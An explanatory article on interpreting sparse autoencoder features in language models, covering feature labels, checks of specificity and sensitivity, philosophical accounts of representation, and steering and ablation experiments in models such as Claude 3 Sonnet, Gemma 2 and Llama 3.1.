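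For each of the three GPT-2 features, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one label and GPT-4o mini wrote the other. The labels disagree, but other information on the feature's page sometimes supports one over the other. The layer-7 feature promotes IFIED, MENT and ITION, which are endings of ordinary words in capitals, such as CERTIFIED. This fits the "capital letters" label better than the "acronyms" label, though DIR and REC could be abbreviations. The promoted tokens don't help distinguish headings from emphasis.

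The layer-0 autoencoder reads the residual stream before the first layer has run, when each vector contains only the token and its position. A feature there can't detect whether a whole phrase is in capitals. Neuronpedia also lists the layer-0 feature's firing rate as 0.000%, which means it is below 0.0005%. The layer-7 feature fires at least 300 times as often. Because the layer-0 feature fires so rarely, it is much more likely to respond to one particular token, like "TEXT", than to capitals in general.

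The layer-1 feature almost certainly concerns the letters "cap" or "caps". Several of the tokens that Neuronpedia lists for it complete words that start with those letters, such as "icum" in "capsicum", "ules" in "capsules" and "itol" in "capitol". GPT-3.5 Turbo's label is about capitalised words, which would mislead a researcher.

Features can also concern capitals as a topic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feature that Neuronpedia labels "uppercase" promotes the word "uppercase" and a programming command for capitalising text. It may fire when a text discusses capitals, whether or not it contains any. According to Neuronpedia, the tokens that the transcoder feature in Gemma 2 2B suppresses most are themselves in capitals, including CHAR, MAT and MED. If this feature does detect text in capitals, its direct effect is to make further capitals less likely.

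Gemma 3 27B has a transcoder feature for shouting. Neuronpedia's list of tokens it promotes includes "shout", "scream" and "cry", mostly in lower case, and nothing in the list suggests a connection to capitals. The closest link between capitals and intensity is in a neuron, rather than a feature, in layer 6 of GPT-2 small. A Neuronpedia user described it as responding to words "where every letter is capitalized to show emphasis", while GPT-4 Turbo's label mentions only emphasis or intensity. Neither description has a score for how well it predicts the neuron's activity.

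### Steering towards lower case and capitals

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, compared the two kinds of direction on the same task, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Some prompts asked for a reply entirely in lower case or capitals. Xie removed that instruction and tested whether adding a direction to the activations could replace it.

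To choose SAE features, Xie ran the prompts with and without the instruction and recorded the layer 31 features at the last token of each prompt. He averaged each feature's strength, took the five strongest under each condition, and discarded any that appeared in both lists. Two features remained for lower case and two for capitals. He computed the difference vector as the average activation with the instruction minus the average without it.

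| Method | Replies in lower case | Replies in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 0% | 0% |
| Written instruction | 80.00% | 70.11% |
| Difference vector | 95.56% | 65.52% |
| SAE features | 91.11% (feature 5821), 92.22% (feature 16364) | 81.61% (feature 14689) |

These percentages come from a single run, with about 90 prompts for lower case and 87 for capitals. On lower case, the difference vector beat the better SAE feature by only three prompts, which could easily be chance. On capitals, the SAE feature succeeded on 14 more prompts than the difference vector. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from one feature in one layer of one model. The scores also measure only the form of the reply, not its quality.

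The usefulness of these features could not be predicted from their automated labels. Feature 5821 is labelled as audio production, feature 16364 as punctuation that structures a conversation, and feature 14689 as rules and restrictions in user agreements. Xie suggests that this last label reflects formal language, which often uses capitals, but no comparable explanation links audio production to lower case. A relevant label didn't guarantee success either. When Xie steered the model towards JSON, a format for structured data, a feature labelled as JavaScript and JSON code succeeded on only 43.9% of prompts, compared with 97.56% for the difference vector.

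Xie's method selects features that become active when a prompt asks for a certain letter case, whereas Lindsey's vector came from a prompt that was itself in capitals. A model could represent "the user is writing in capitals" and "I should write in capitals" separately, so a direction for one might not work for the other.

### Letter case, emphasis or loudness

Text in capitals can be an acronym, a heading, a stressed word or a shout, and these often occur together. A direction that responds to an angry message in capitals could represent any of them, or a mixture. Researchers can tell the possibilities apart only with texts in which they separate:

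| Text | Capitals | Acronym | Heading | Emphasis | Loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe belongs to NASA. | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| CHAPTER ONE | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Please do NOT bend this envelope. | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| She screamed across the car park. | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A direction for loudness should respond to the scream but not to NASA, and a direction for letter case should do the opposite. We can't tell which pattern holds from Lindsey's single reply, or from a label based on a feature's strongest examples if most of them are headlines. The model might also have one variable covering both, because it was trained on the writing of people online, who often use capitals to shout. "Capital letters" and "loudness" would then each describe only part of that variable.

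## What the texts that activate a feature can show

If a feature seems to fire on Arabic script, researchers can check it against millions of tokens instead of judging from a few examples, because a program can tell which characters are Arabic. Bricken and colleagues ran checks of this kind in 2023 on several features of their one-layer model, and the results are still some of the clearest evidence that an SAE feature can match a concept closely.

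### Features that a program can check

For each token, Bricken and colleagues calculated how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole:

score = log( P(token | Arabic script) / P(token) )

Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, about 600 times its share of the training data. The proportion of active tokens in Arabic script rose with the feature's strength, from 25% when it was barely active to 98% above a strength of 5. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its strength, so the activations on other text, which are mostly weak, affect the output less than their number suggests.

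The feature was less sensitive than it was specific, so anyone who used it alone to detect Arabic would miss some of the text. In a random sample of text, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A second feature for Arabic script fired in exactly those places. Some Arabic letters take up two tokens, and the main feature usually fired only on the second token, while a third feature fired on the first.

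Both kinds of error lower the correlation between a feature's activation strength and the program's output. For the Arabic script feature, this correlation was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues tested three more features the same way, including one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and symbols.

| Feature | Correlation | A source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
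| DNA sequences | 0.80 | The program rejects sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover some of the tokens |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature fires on the first part of many letters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The program also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature |

A low correlation can come from errors in the program. When Bricken and colleagues read examples on which the DNA feature and the program disagreed, the feature was right in all but two. For instance, the program hadn't counted "TGG AGT" as DNA because of the space. The researchers chose these four features for being easy to test, so the results don't show how well a typical feature matches its concept.

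### Human ratings

Most features have no such test, because it would be hard to write a program that recognises, for example, text about fantasy games. Bricken and colleagues therefore relied on human judgement for a wider sample. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated a mixture of features and neurons blind. The team divided each unit's range of activations, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at the top of their range. Jermyn then scored each interval on how well it fitted his overall explanation of the unit, taking into account the tokens that the unit promoted.

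One rater, a member of the team that built the method, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The median for feature intervals was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. One team member's scores are a weak basis for an exact figure, but a slightly generous reading of the features would not explain so large a gap.

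### One concept in several languages and in images

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on text about the bridge in several languages. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Russian, Korean and Greek, and deleted any English in parentheses. In every version, this feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

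A feature that detected a particular spelling could not respond to both text about the bridge and pictures of it. The response to pictures is especially informative because the autoencoder could not have learned what the bridge looks like. The language model must already have produced similar activations for the pictures and the text, at least along this feature's direction, so the result is evidence about the model as well as the autoencoder.

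Templeton and colleagues also tested a feature by ruling out other explanations one at a time. It fired on a Python program with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". It also fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on typos in English prose, so it wasn't a general typo detector. And it fired on division by zero and invalid function inputs, so it wasn't limited to typos in code. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them. The same approach could show whether the capital-letter features on Neuronpedia concern letter case, headings or emphasis.

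Another feature fired on the names of functions that add numbers. It fired on "bar" when the program defined "bar" as addition, but not when it defined "bar" as multiplication. It also fired when "bar" called another function that did the adding. The name was the same each time, so the feature must have depended on what the function did.

All these features are less precise when they activate weakly. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 activations of each feature on how well the text fitted the feature's description. It rated the strong activations of all four features tested as highly consistent with their descriptions. The bridge feature also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure activated weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

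Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for weak activations that don't fit a feature's description. The strength of a feature might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is. Interference between features might cause false activations in the model itself, or the autoencoder might have separated the features badly. The description might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly in weak activations. Weak activations are errors under some of these explanations and part of what the feature represents under others.

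### Scoring automated labels

To rate more features, Bricken and colleagues had Claude label each one and then use the label to predict how strongly the feature would fire on each token of new passages. Each feature's score was the rank correlation between 540 predictions and the true values. Half the passages came from across the feature's range of activation, since a rare feature would hardly ever fire in random text. Features scored significantly higher than neurons. Claude also used the labels to identify which tokens a feature promotes, and was correct 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

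A label can still score highly when it describes a feature poorly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither. If the test is to predict whether the feature fires on such a sample, the label "mentions of Socrates" gets a perfect score, because "no" is always the right answer. Any other label for something rare would do just as well. Adding passages on which the feature fires helps only if they include both triggers, and a selection of the strongest examples might contain only mentions of Socrates.

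Predicting how strongly a feature activates, rather than just whether it does, creates another problem. A common method divides the range from zero to the feature's maximum into ten equal bins. If a feature usually activates at strengths between 1 and 5 but once reaches 100, nearly all its activations fall into the lowest bin. A label could then score well without distinguishing an activation of 1 from one of 5.

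These scores also start from text on which the feature is known to fire, so they provide little information about sensitivity, a problem that *Scaling Monosemanticity* left largely open. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests sensitivity by giving a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and having it write new texts like them. The sensitivity score is the share of the new texts on which the feature fires. Some features that looked perfectly interpretable had only moderate or low sensitivity scores. In early experiments, giving the writing model the automated label as well as the passages made its texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the label led it away from what the passages had in common.

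The cause of an activation may also lie outside the displayed passage, since a feature browser typically shows only a few tokens on either side of the activating token. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) note that a snippet copied back into the model may not produce the same activation. The five PhD students they watched using such a tool often asked for the full text.

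### The features that carry the most activation

An average label score usually counts every feature equally, whether it dominates thousands of tokens or hardly ever fires. Zhang and Wang instead group features by what they call dominance, a feature's share of the total activation on a token:

dominance = strength of the feature / sum of the strengths of all features

If three features are active on a token with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. Averaging over many tokens gives each feature's mean dominance. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders, with dictionaries of roughly 4,000 to 128,000 features. The ten features that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on each token, and for more than 30% in some autoencoders.

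To score each label, a language model used the label alone to rank three passages on which the feature was weak, moderate and strong. Only a completely correct order counted, so guessing would succeed one time in six. A check on 80 artificial features compared the correct label with one that swapped the strong and moderate activations. The ranking test scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. The binned method did so for 67, and methods that test only whether a feature fires for at most 22.

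The quarter of features with the highest dominance scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it appeared in 65% of the autoencoders. It was larger for some designs, such as BatchTopK, where the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant quarter 69.9%. JumpReLU autoencoders and a related design called Gated showed no significant difference. Zhang and Wang think this may be because the ones they used had many features active at once.

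The features that account for most of an activation are somewhat harder to explain than the others, though they can still be interpreted. A researcher who inspects features at random will therefore find them slightly easier to explain than one who inspects these dominant features. Dominance measures only a feature's share of the activation, not how much later layers use it.

The dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median autoencoder, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average feature. Some redundant pairs fire on different texts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an autoencoder for the small open model Pythia-160M, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316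 and 57 times in the sample, but only seven times together. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in nearly the same way.

The texts that activate these two features suggest two different concepts, one for each kind of word, but the features' effects suggest that the autoencoder has divided a single variable between them. A label based on examples would describe when each feature fires, but not what the two have in common.

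### Errors and the disjunction problem

Suppose that 70% of a feature's activations are on shouting and the rest are on headings and acronyms. Its specificity is 70% under the label "shouting", because the headings and acronyms count as errors, but 100% under either "text in capitals" or "shouting, headings or acronyms".

Testing sensitivity rules out some labels. If the feature fails to fire on most capitals in product names, then "text in capitals" is too broad. But a label that lists exactly the texts on which a feature fires is always perfectly specific and perfectly sensitive, even for a polysemantic feature. The firing pattern alone therefore can't establish that a feature has one meaning, or which of its activations are mistakes.

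Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that comes from Jerry Fodor's work in the 1980s. If a fox on a dark night makes someone think "dog", the thought is a mistake. But if a thought's content were whatever causes it, the content would be "dog or fox on a dark night", and the thought would be correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation in machine learning has to deal with this problem. It adds that a causal chain has many stages. Reflected light and an image on the retina come between a dog and a neural activation, and it isn't obvious why the activation should represent the dog instead of one of those. Likewise, a feature that fires on an angry message could represent the writer's anger, the capital letters or the particular tokens that encode them.

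Information alone does not solve the problem. Smoke carries information about fire because the two occur together. Fred Dretske developed this idea into a theory, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects it with training probes on a model's activations. But on Dretske's definition, smoke can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. If representing something meant carrying information in this sense, no representation could be false.

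Ruth Millikan and other philosophers look to a state's history instead. On their view, a representation has a function it acquired because detecting something was useful in the past, and it is wrong when it occurs without that thing. Language models did not evolve, but training might give their internal states functions in a similar way. Suppose a model learned to detect shouting because this improved its predictions, since shouted text usually continues in capitals. Firing on "NASA" in an ordinary sentence would then be an error, because the next word is usually in lower case. This reasoning applies to an underlying feature of the model. An SAE feature was trained to reconstruct activations, and that history gives no reason to prefer "shouting" over "capitals" as its content.

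### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for an activation to misrepresent the property. She regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition.

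Researchers can test for information with a probe. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is the amount by which they reduce uncertainty about it:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Apart from sampling error, a probe's average loss on new texts can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so the activation carries at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about Z. For example, if half the texts are in capitals, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a text is in capitals.

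To test whether a model uses the information an activation carries about a property, Harding proposes an intervention that makes the property harder to read from the activation but leaves everything else unchanged. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. Because we can't know exactly how later layers read the property, she requires the intervention to make it harder for every plausible probe to detect. Leaving everything else unchanged is also difficult. An intervention that removes information about capital letters might also remove information about shouting, and the effect on the output could come from either.

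On this account, an activation misrepresents a property when it leads later layers to treat the text as having a property it lacks. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT, an older language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, researchers need to know what representing a word as a verb normally does in the model.

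The same approach offers a practical way to decide what the feature that fires on shouting, headings and acronyms represents. If later layers respond to it on "NASA" as they would on a shout, for instance by making an exclamation mark more likely, the feature misrepresents the acronym as shouting. If they use it only to predict the letter case of the text that follows, "capitals" is the better description, and the feature is not wrong to fire on the acronym.

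Other philosophers doubt that misrepresentation should be a separate criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's successes and failures, so the possibility of misrepresentation isn't needed to diagnose a representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant in its own set of requirements for beliefs. Neither objection helps someone choose between "shouting" and "capitals" as a label, because they still need to know which activations would count as errors.

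### Features, concepts and beliefs

A feature might also represent something without being a concept. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses the feature for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, in Claude 3 Sonnet. A person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept. Similarly, the feature might indicate that the model is behaving sycophantically without being the model's concept of sycophancy. To show that it is a concept, researchers would need evidence that the model uses it to represent sycophancy, perhaps as part of a goal.

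Knowing a model's concepts would not be enough to know its beliefs. Chalmers points out that if features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be something the model takes to be true, a goal, or a supposition it is exploring. A list of active features doesn't specify how the concepts combine or which of these attitudes the model has towards the result. Some features might stand for whole propositions or for attitudes such as uncertainty, but Chalmers rules out the possibility that every proposition has its own feature.

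He also explains why the texts that activate a feature are better evidence for some concepts than for others. Theories based on information work well for perception, where a state can correlate with edges or cats. They work less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use do better there but often leave the exact content undetermined, so many philosophers combine the two kinds of theory.

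### A causal account of plural nouns

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, use both the causes and the effects of features to study grammatical number in detail. They treat a language model's prompt as a stimulus and its output as a response, and define a feature's meaning as its place in the causal chains that connect the two. A plural feature is then one that plural nouns activate and that makes the model more likely to produce plural verbs, such as "are" instead of "is".

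Most of their experiments used Pythia-70m, a very small open model. They wrote or adapted pairs of prompts such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", and looked for features whose strengths barely overlapped between the two. They then set a feature in one prompt to its value in the other, and measured how much the model's preference changed across 367 pairs of verbs. On their scale, 0 means the swap had no effect and 1 means the model's preference moved all the way to that of the other prompt.

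Several features in Pythia's first layer of token vectors passed both tests, but they activated on different kinds of words. One fired mainly on plural words for people, such as "women" and "children". Another fired more on words for objects, including "lamps" and "buckets", and a third had an odd mixture of art, learning and religion, with "poems", "textbooks" and "saints" among its strongest tokens. All of them affected verbs in the same direction. A complete label for one of these features would have to include both the shared effect, as "plural noun" does, and the kind of words that activate it, such as "people" or "religion and art".

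The tokens that most strongly activate the third feature also include "Davies" and "Richards", which are usually singular surnames. The list alone doesn't show whether these are errors or whether the feature partly represents words that end in "s". According to Solinsky and Pakhomov, finding out would require checking how the feature affects the verb. If it makes the model more likely to write "Davies are", then it represents the surname as a plural.

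Researchers found hardly any features for singular nouns in Pythia, which seems to treat singular as the default and mark only plurals. Tests on the larger Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. For sentences such as "The men that the dog sees", replacing the value of Gemma's main plural feature with its value for a singular subject moved the verb preference 0.56 of the way to singular. The reverse swap moved it only 0.26 of the way to plural, though Llama's main feature showed the opposite pattern. A model may represent singular nouns by the absence of a plural feature, so failing to find a "singular" feature doesn't show that the model doesn't represent them.

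The texts that activate a feature and the effects of changing it can each mislead when considered alone. Pythia has features that fire on plural nouns but have no effect on the verb when researchers change them. It also has a feature in its fifth layer that strongly promotes plural verbs when researchers set it to a high value after a phrase like "The man that the dog sees". When Solinsky and Pakhomov measured this feature during normal operation, it followed the number of the nearer noun, "dog", rather than that of the subject, "man". The model therefore doesn't use the feature to make a verb agree with a distant subject, even though activating it artificially can produce the right verb.

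## What happens when a feature is amplified or removed

To test whether a language model uses a feature, researchers change the feature while the model runs and see how the output differs. They can steer the model by adding the feature's decoder direction to the activation, or ablate the feature by removing its contribution.

### Adding and subtracting a direction

Steering changes an activation h to

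h′ = h + αd

where d is the feature's decoder direction and α is the strength of the intervention. Researchers often set α as a multiple of the highest strength they have recorded for the feature, because a strength of 5 may be ordinary for one feature and extreme for another. A negative α suppresses the feature. A variant called clamping fixes the feature at a chosen strength c, whatever its current strength z:

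h′ = h + (c − z)d

Ablation is clamping at zero:

h′ = h − zd

Ablation therefore does nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive. These formulas also leave the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place. If researchers replaced the activation with its reconstruction minus one feature, losing the error would also change the output, and they couldn't tell the two effects apart. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* by comparing a run that uses the full reconstruction with one that uses the reconstruction minus the feature.

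Successful steering shows that a direction is sufficient to change the output, but not that the model normally uses the direction to produce that output. The Pythia feature, for example, can force a plural verb but ordinarily follows the wrong noun. Ablation tests whether the model needs a feature on a given text, but the model may use a feature even if removing it changes nothing. If two features both indicate that a text is in capitals, and a later layer responds when either is active, researchers would have to remove both to see that the model uses them. A change in the output can also mislead, because removing any direction disturbs the activation. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with the effect of removing other features that are about as active.

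### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known steering experiment used the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its maximum strength, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. For a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model steered this way. The researchers had labelled the feature using only texts on which it fires and then steered the model on prompts where it was inactive, so the result could have contradicted the label. But clamping the feature to ten times its maximum gives the model's later layers input far outside what they normally receive.

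The experiments with the code error feature are more informative about its normal role because they both increased and decreased its activation. Clamping the feature to a high value on a correct program made the model produce an error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on a faulty program made the model predict the output the program would have had without the bug. With the same negative clamp and a prompt that ended with the marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the program correctly, though this depended on the details of the prompt.

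Templeton and colleagues also used ablation to trace how the model completed "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They removed each active feature in turn and measured how this changed the gap between the scores for "Sacramento", the right answer, and "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These were hard to find by activation strength, since the Lakers feature ranked only 70th and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

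Ablating every active feature requires a separate run for each, so the team also tried an estimate called attribution:

attribution = z × (d · g)

Here the gradient g gives the rate at which the gap between the two scores changes as the activation moves in each direction. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects.

Templeton and colleagues used a second prompt, about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, to test whether these features were merely related to the topic. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as one would expect if the model uses those two to work out the state. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and they found no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts.

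### An Eiffel Tower feature in Llama

Researchers later tried to reproduce the Golden Gate demonstration in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using an Eiffel Tower feature from layer 15 of 32. The feature's highest recorded strength was 4.77, so Anthropic's multiplier of ten would have meant steering at about 48, but steering above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

Amplifying the feature worked only within a narrow range of strengths, and that range depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked the model who it was, the reply at a strength of 8 described a large metal structure in the first person, but at 11 it was meaningless repetition. When the prompt asked for business ideas, the reply clearly mentioned the tower at 11 and showed no obvious effect at 8. The best strength overall was about half the typical length of an activation vector in that layer. At that setting, the replies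 scored about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency, on a scale of 0 to 2 graded by a language model. Telling the model to mention the tower worked better than amplifying the feature.

Steering several Eiffel Tower features together was hardly better than steering a single good one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a similar result on three other tasks, where adding more top-ranked features eventually stopped helping or made steering worse with every selection method tested.

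### Failures and near misses

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a wider replication on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. One coffee feature behaved much as Anthropic's results suggest. Amplifying it changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and suppressing it removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast drink grown in Brazil. Features for sadness and for conditional phrases such as "would have" also steered the model in line with their labels.

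Other features did not have the effects their labels suggested. One was wrongly labeled "references to coffee" but consistently fires on the token "coff". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Amplifying a feature for pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at three different strengths.

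Small changes in strength could also produce a different answer. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5 and hot tea at 6 and 8, by which point the grammar had begun to fail. These individual examples don't establish how common such failures are, but they show that a feature with a sensible label and one successful demonstration may not steer predictably on the next prompt.

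### Removing features for single words

Features that fire on a single word are good for testing necessity because there is little doubt about what they should affect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed such features from every layer covered by seven sets of public autoencoders. They chose features whose decoder direction was close to the model's starting vector for one token and much further from any other token's. They ran 4,096 passages of web text through each model, removed each feature wherever it fired, and recorded the average change in the model's score for the feature's token. For comparison, they removed random features of similar strength from the same autoencoder.

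In 178 of 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the score significantly more than removing the random ones.

| Language model | Autoencoders | Layers with a significant effect | Features whose token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
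| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

The effects were often small. With Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B, the average change in score was −0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.26 in the last quarter. If the other scores stay the same, a change of −0.26 reduces the odds of the token by about 23%, and a change of −0.02 reduces them by 2%. But removing early features disrupted the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as removing late features did.

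The test is also narrower than the word "necessary" suggests. A feature for "coffee" fires when "coffee" has just appeared, and Cho and colleagues measured the score for "coffee" as the next token. A lower score means the model is less likely to repeat the word, but the model may still be able to answer a question about coffee.

The last column of the table measures redundancy. Cho and colleagues projected the activation onto the vocabulary immediately after the ablation and counted how often the token's rank had at most doubled. With Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, this happened for nearly all features, so the rest of the activation still contained much the same information about the token. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference between families of autoencoders mainly to how each was trained. However, the two Llama Scope rows also involve different language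 models from the other rows, which could explain some of the difference.

Comparisons within one language model are more convincing than comparisons across models. For 627 pairs of features matched by token, removing the BatchTopK feature disturbed later layers more than removing the Gemma Scope one. The activation function alone doesn't explain this result, because when the autoencoders differed only in their activation function, JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK features. How necessary a feature seems can therefore depend on which autoencoder produced it, even in the same language model.

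Removing several features together can reveal a role that doesn't show when they are removed one at a time. Hoang and colleagues removed groups of features in Gemma 2 2B on tasks the model must solve from the prompt alone. In one task, the prompt pairs certain words with an arbitrary answer, such as "produce" and "smell" with "find", and the model must give the right answer when those words reappear among others. The researchers selected features that were active at the final token on at least 90% of examples. Removing nine such features from a TopK autoencoder reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random features of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average.

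Removing the targeted features had a larger effect than removing the random ones in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, but the difference was sometimes small. On a copying task with a ReLU autoencoder, accuracy was 95.7% after the targeted removal and 98.3% after the random one. These results show that the model relies on the targeted groups of features, but not that it needs every feature in them.

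### Input features and output features

A feature can detect something in the text without making the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly reflect the text so far, from output features, which mainly influence the next token. A feature's input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its decoder direction most promotes.

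To calculate the output score, they steer the model strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the listed token that ranks highest:

output score = (1 − r′/V)p′ − (1 − r/V)p

Here p is the token's probability, r is its rank, V is the vocabulary size, and the primes mark the values after steering. For a token near the top of the ranking, r/V is almost zero, so the score is roughly how much steering raises the token's probability.

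A feature from layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at moderate strengths had no visible effect on a story about a woman. At a high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a feature for hair in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

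Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. High input scores appeared mostly in the first half of each model, and high output scores mostly in the last third. Features in the middle layers scored low on both. Few features scored high on both.

Choosing features by output score made steering more effective. Steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens without filtering, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only the highest-scoring features. This test partly overlaps with the selection, since both depend on whether steering promotes the same list of tokens. AxBench, a benchmark where a language model grades the steered replies, is a more independent test. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average grade from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

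Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found a similar division using only the trained weights. They compared the tokens that a feature's encoder direction responds to with the tokens its decoder direction promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early features matched a coherent group of input tokens, but hardly any matched a group of output tokens. By the last layer, over half matched a group of output tokens. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so the two calculations gave similar results. In both, the most word-like features were in the early and late layers.

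Liu and Deng checked the calculation by removing features that it linked to particular tokens and comparing the effect with that of removing an unlinked feature active at the same position. Removing the linked feature changed its token's score more in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and the model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, much larger than Cho and colleagues' averages. One likely reason is that Liu and Deng removed each feature from the text on which it was strongest, while Cho and colleagues averaged over every place where it was active.

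Some features affect attention without being tied to any word. In the attention part of a layer, each token has a query vector and a key vector, and information flows to a token from earlier ones whose keys match its query. Liu and Deng found features that strongly affect these matches in the next layer. When they removed features they had identified from the weights as shaping queries, attention typically changed at least 43 times as much as when they removed comparison features. Someone who steered with such a feature and looked for a related word in the output might wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

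### The same feature in different contexts

Because later layers can change a feature's effect on the output, the effect can differ from one prompt to another. Hoang and colleagues measured how much the effect varies by removing the same feature from many prompts and recording the change in the scores of all possible next tokens. They treated each change as a vector and calculated the average cosine similarity between pairs:

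consistency = average of cos(Δₐ, Δ_b) over all pairs of prompts a and b

The result is close to 1 if removing the feature always changes the scores in the same direction.

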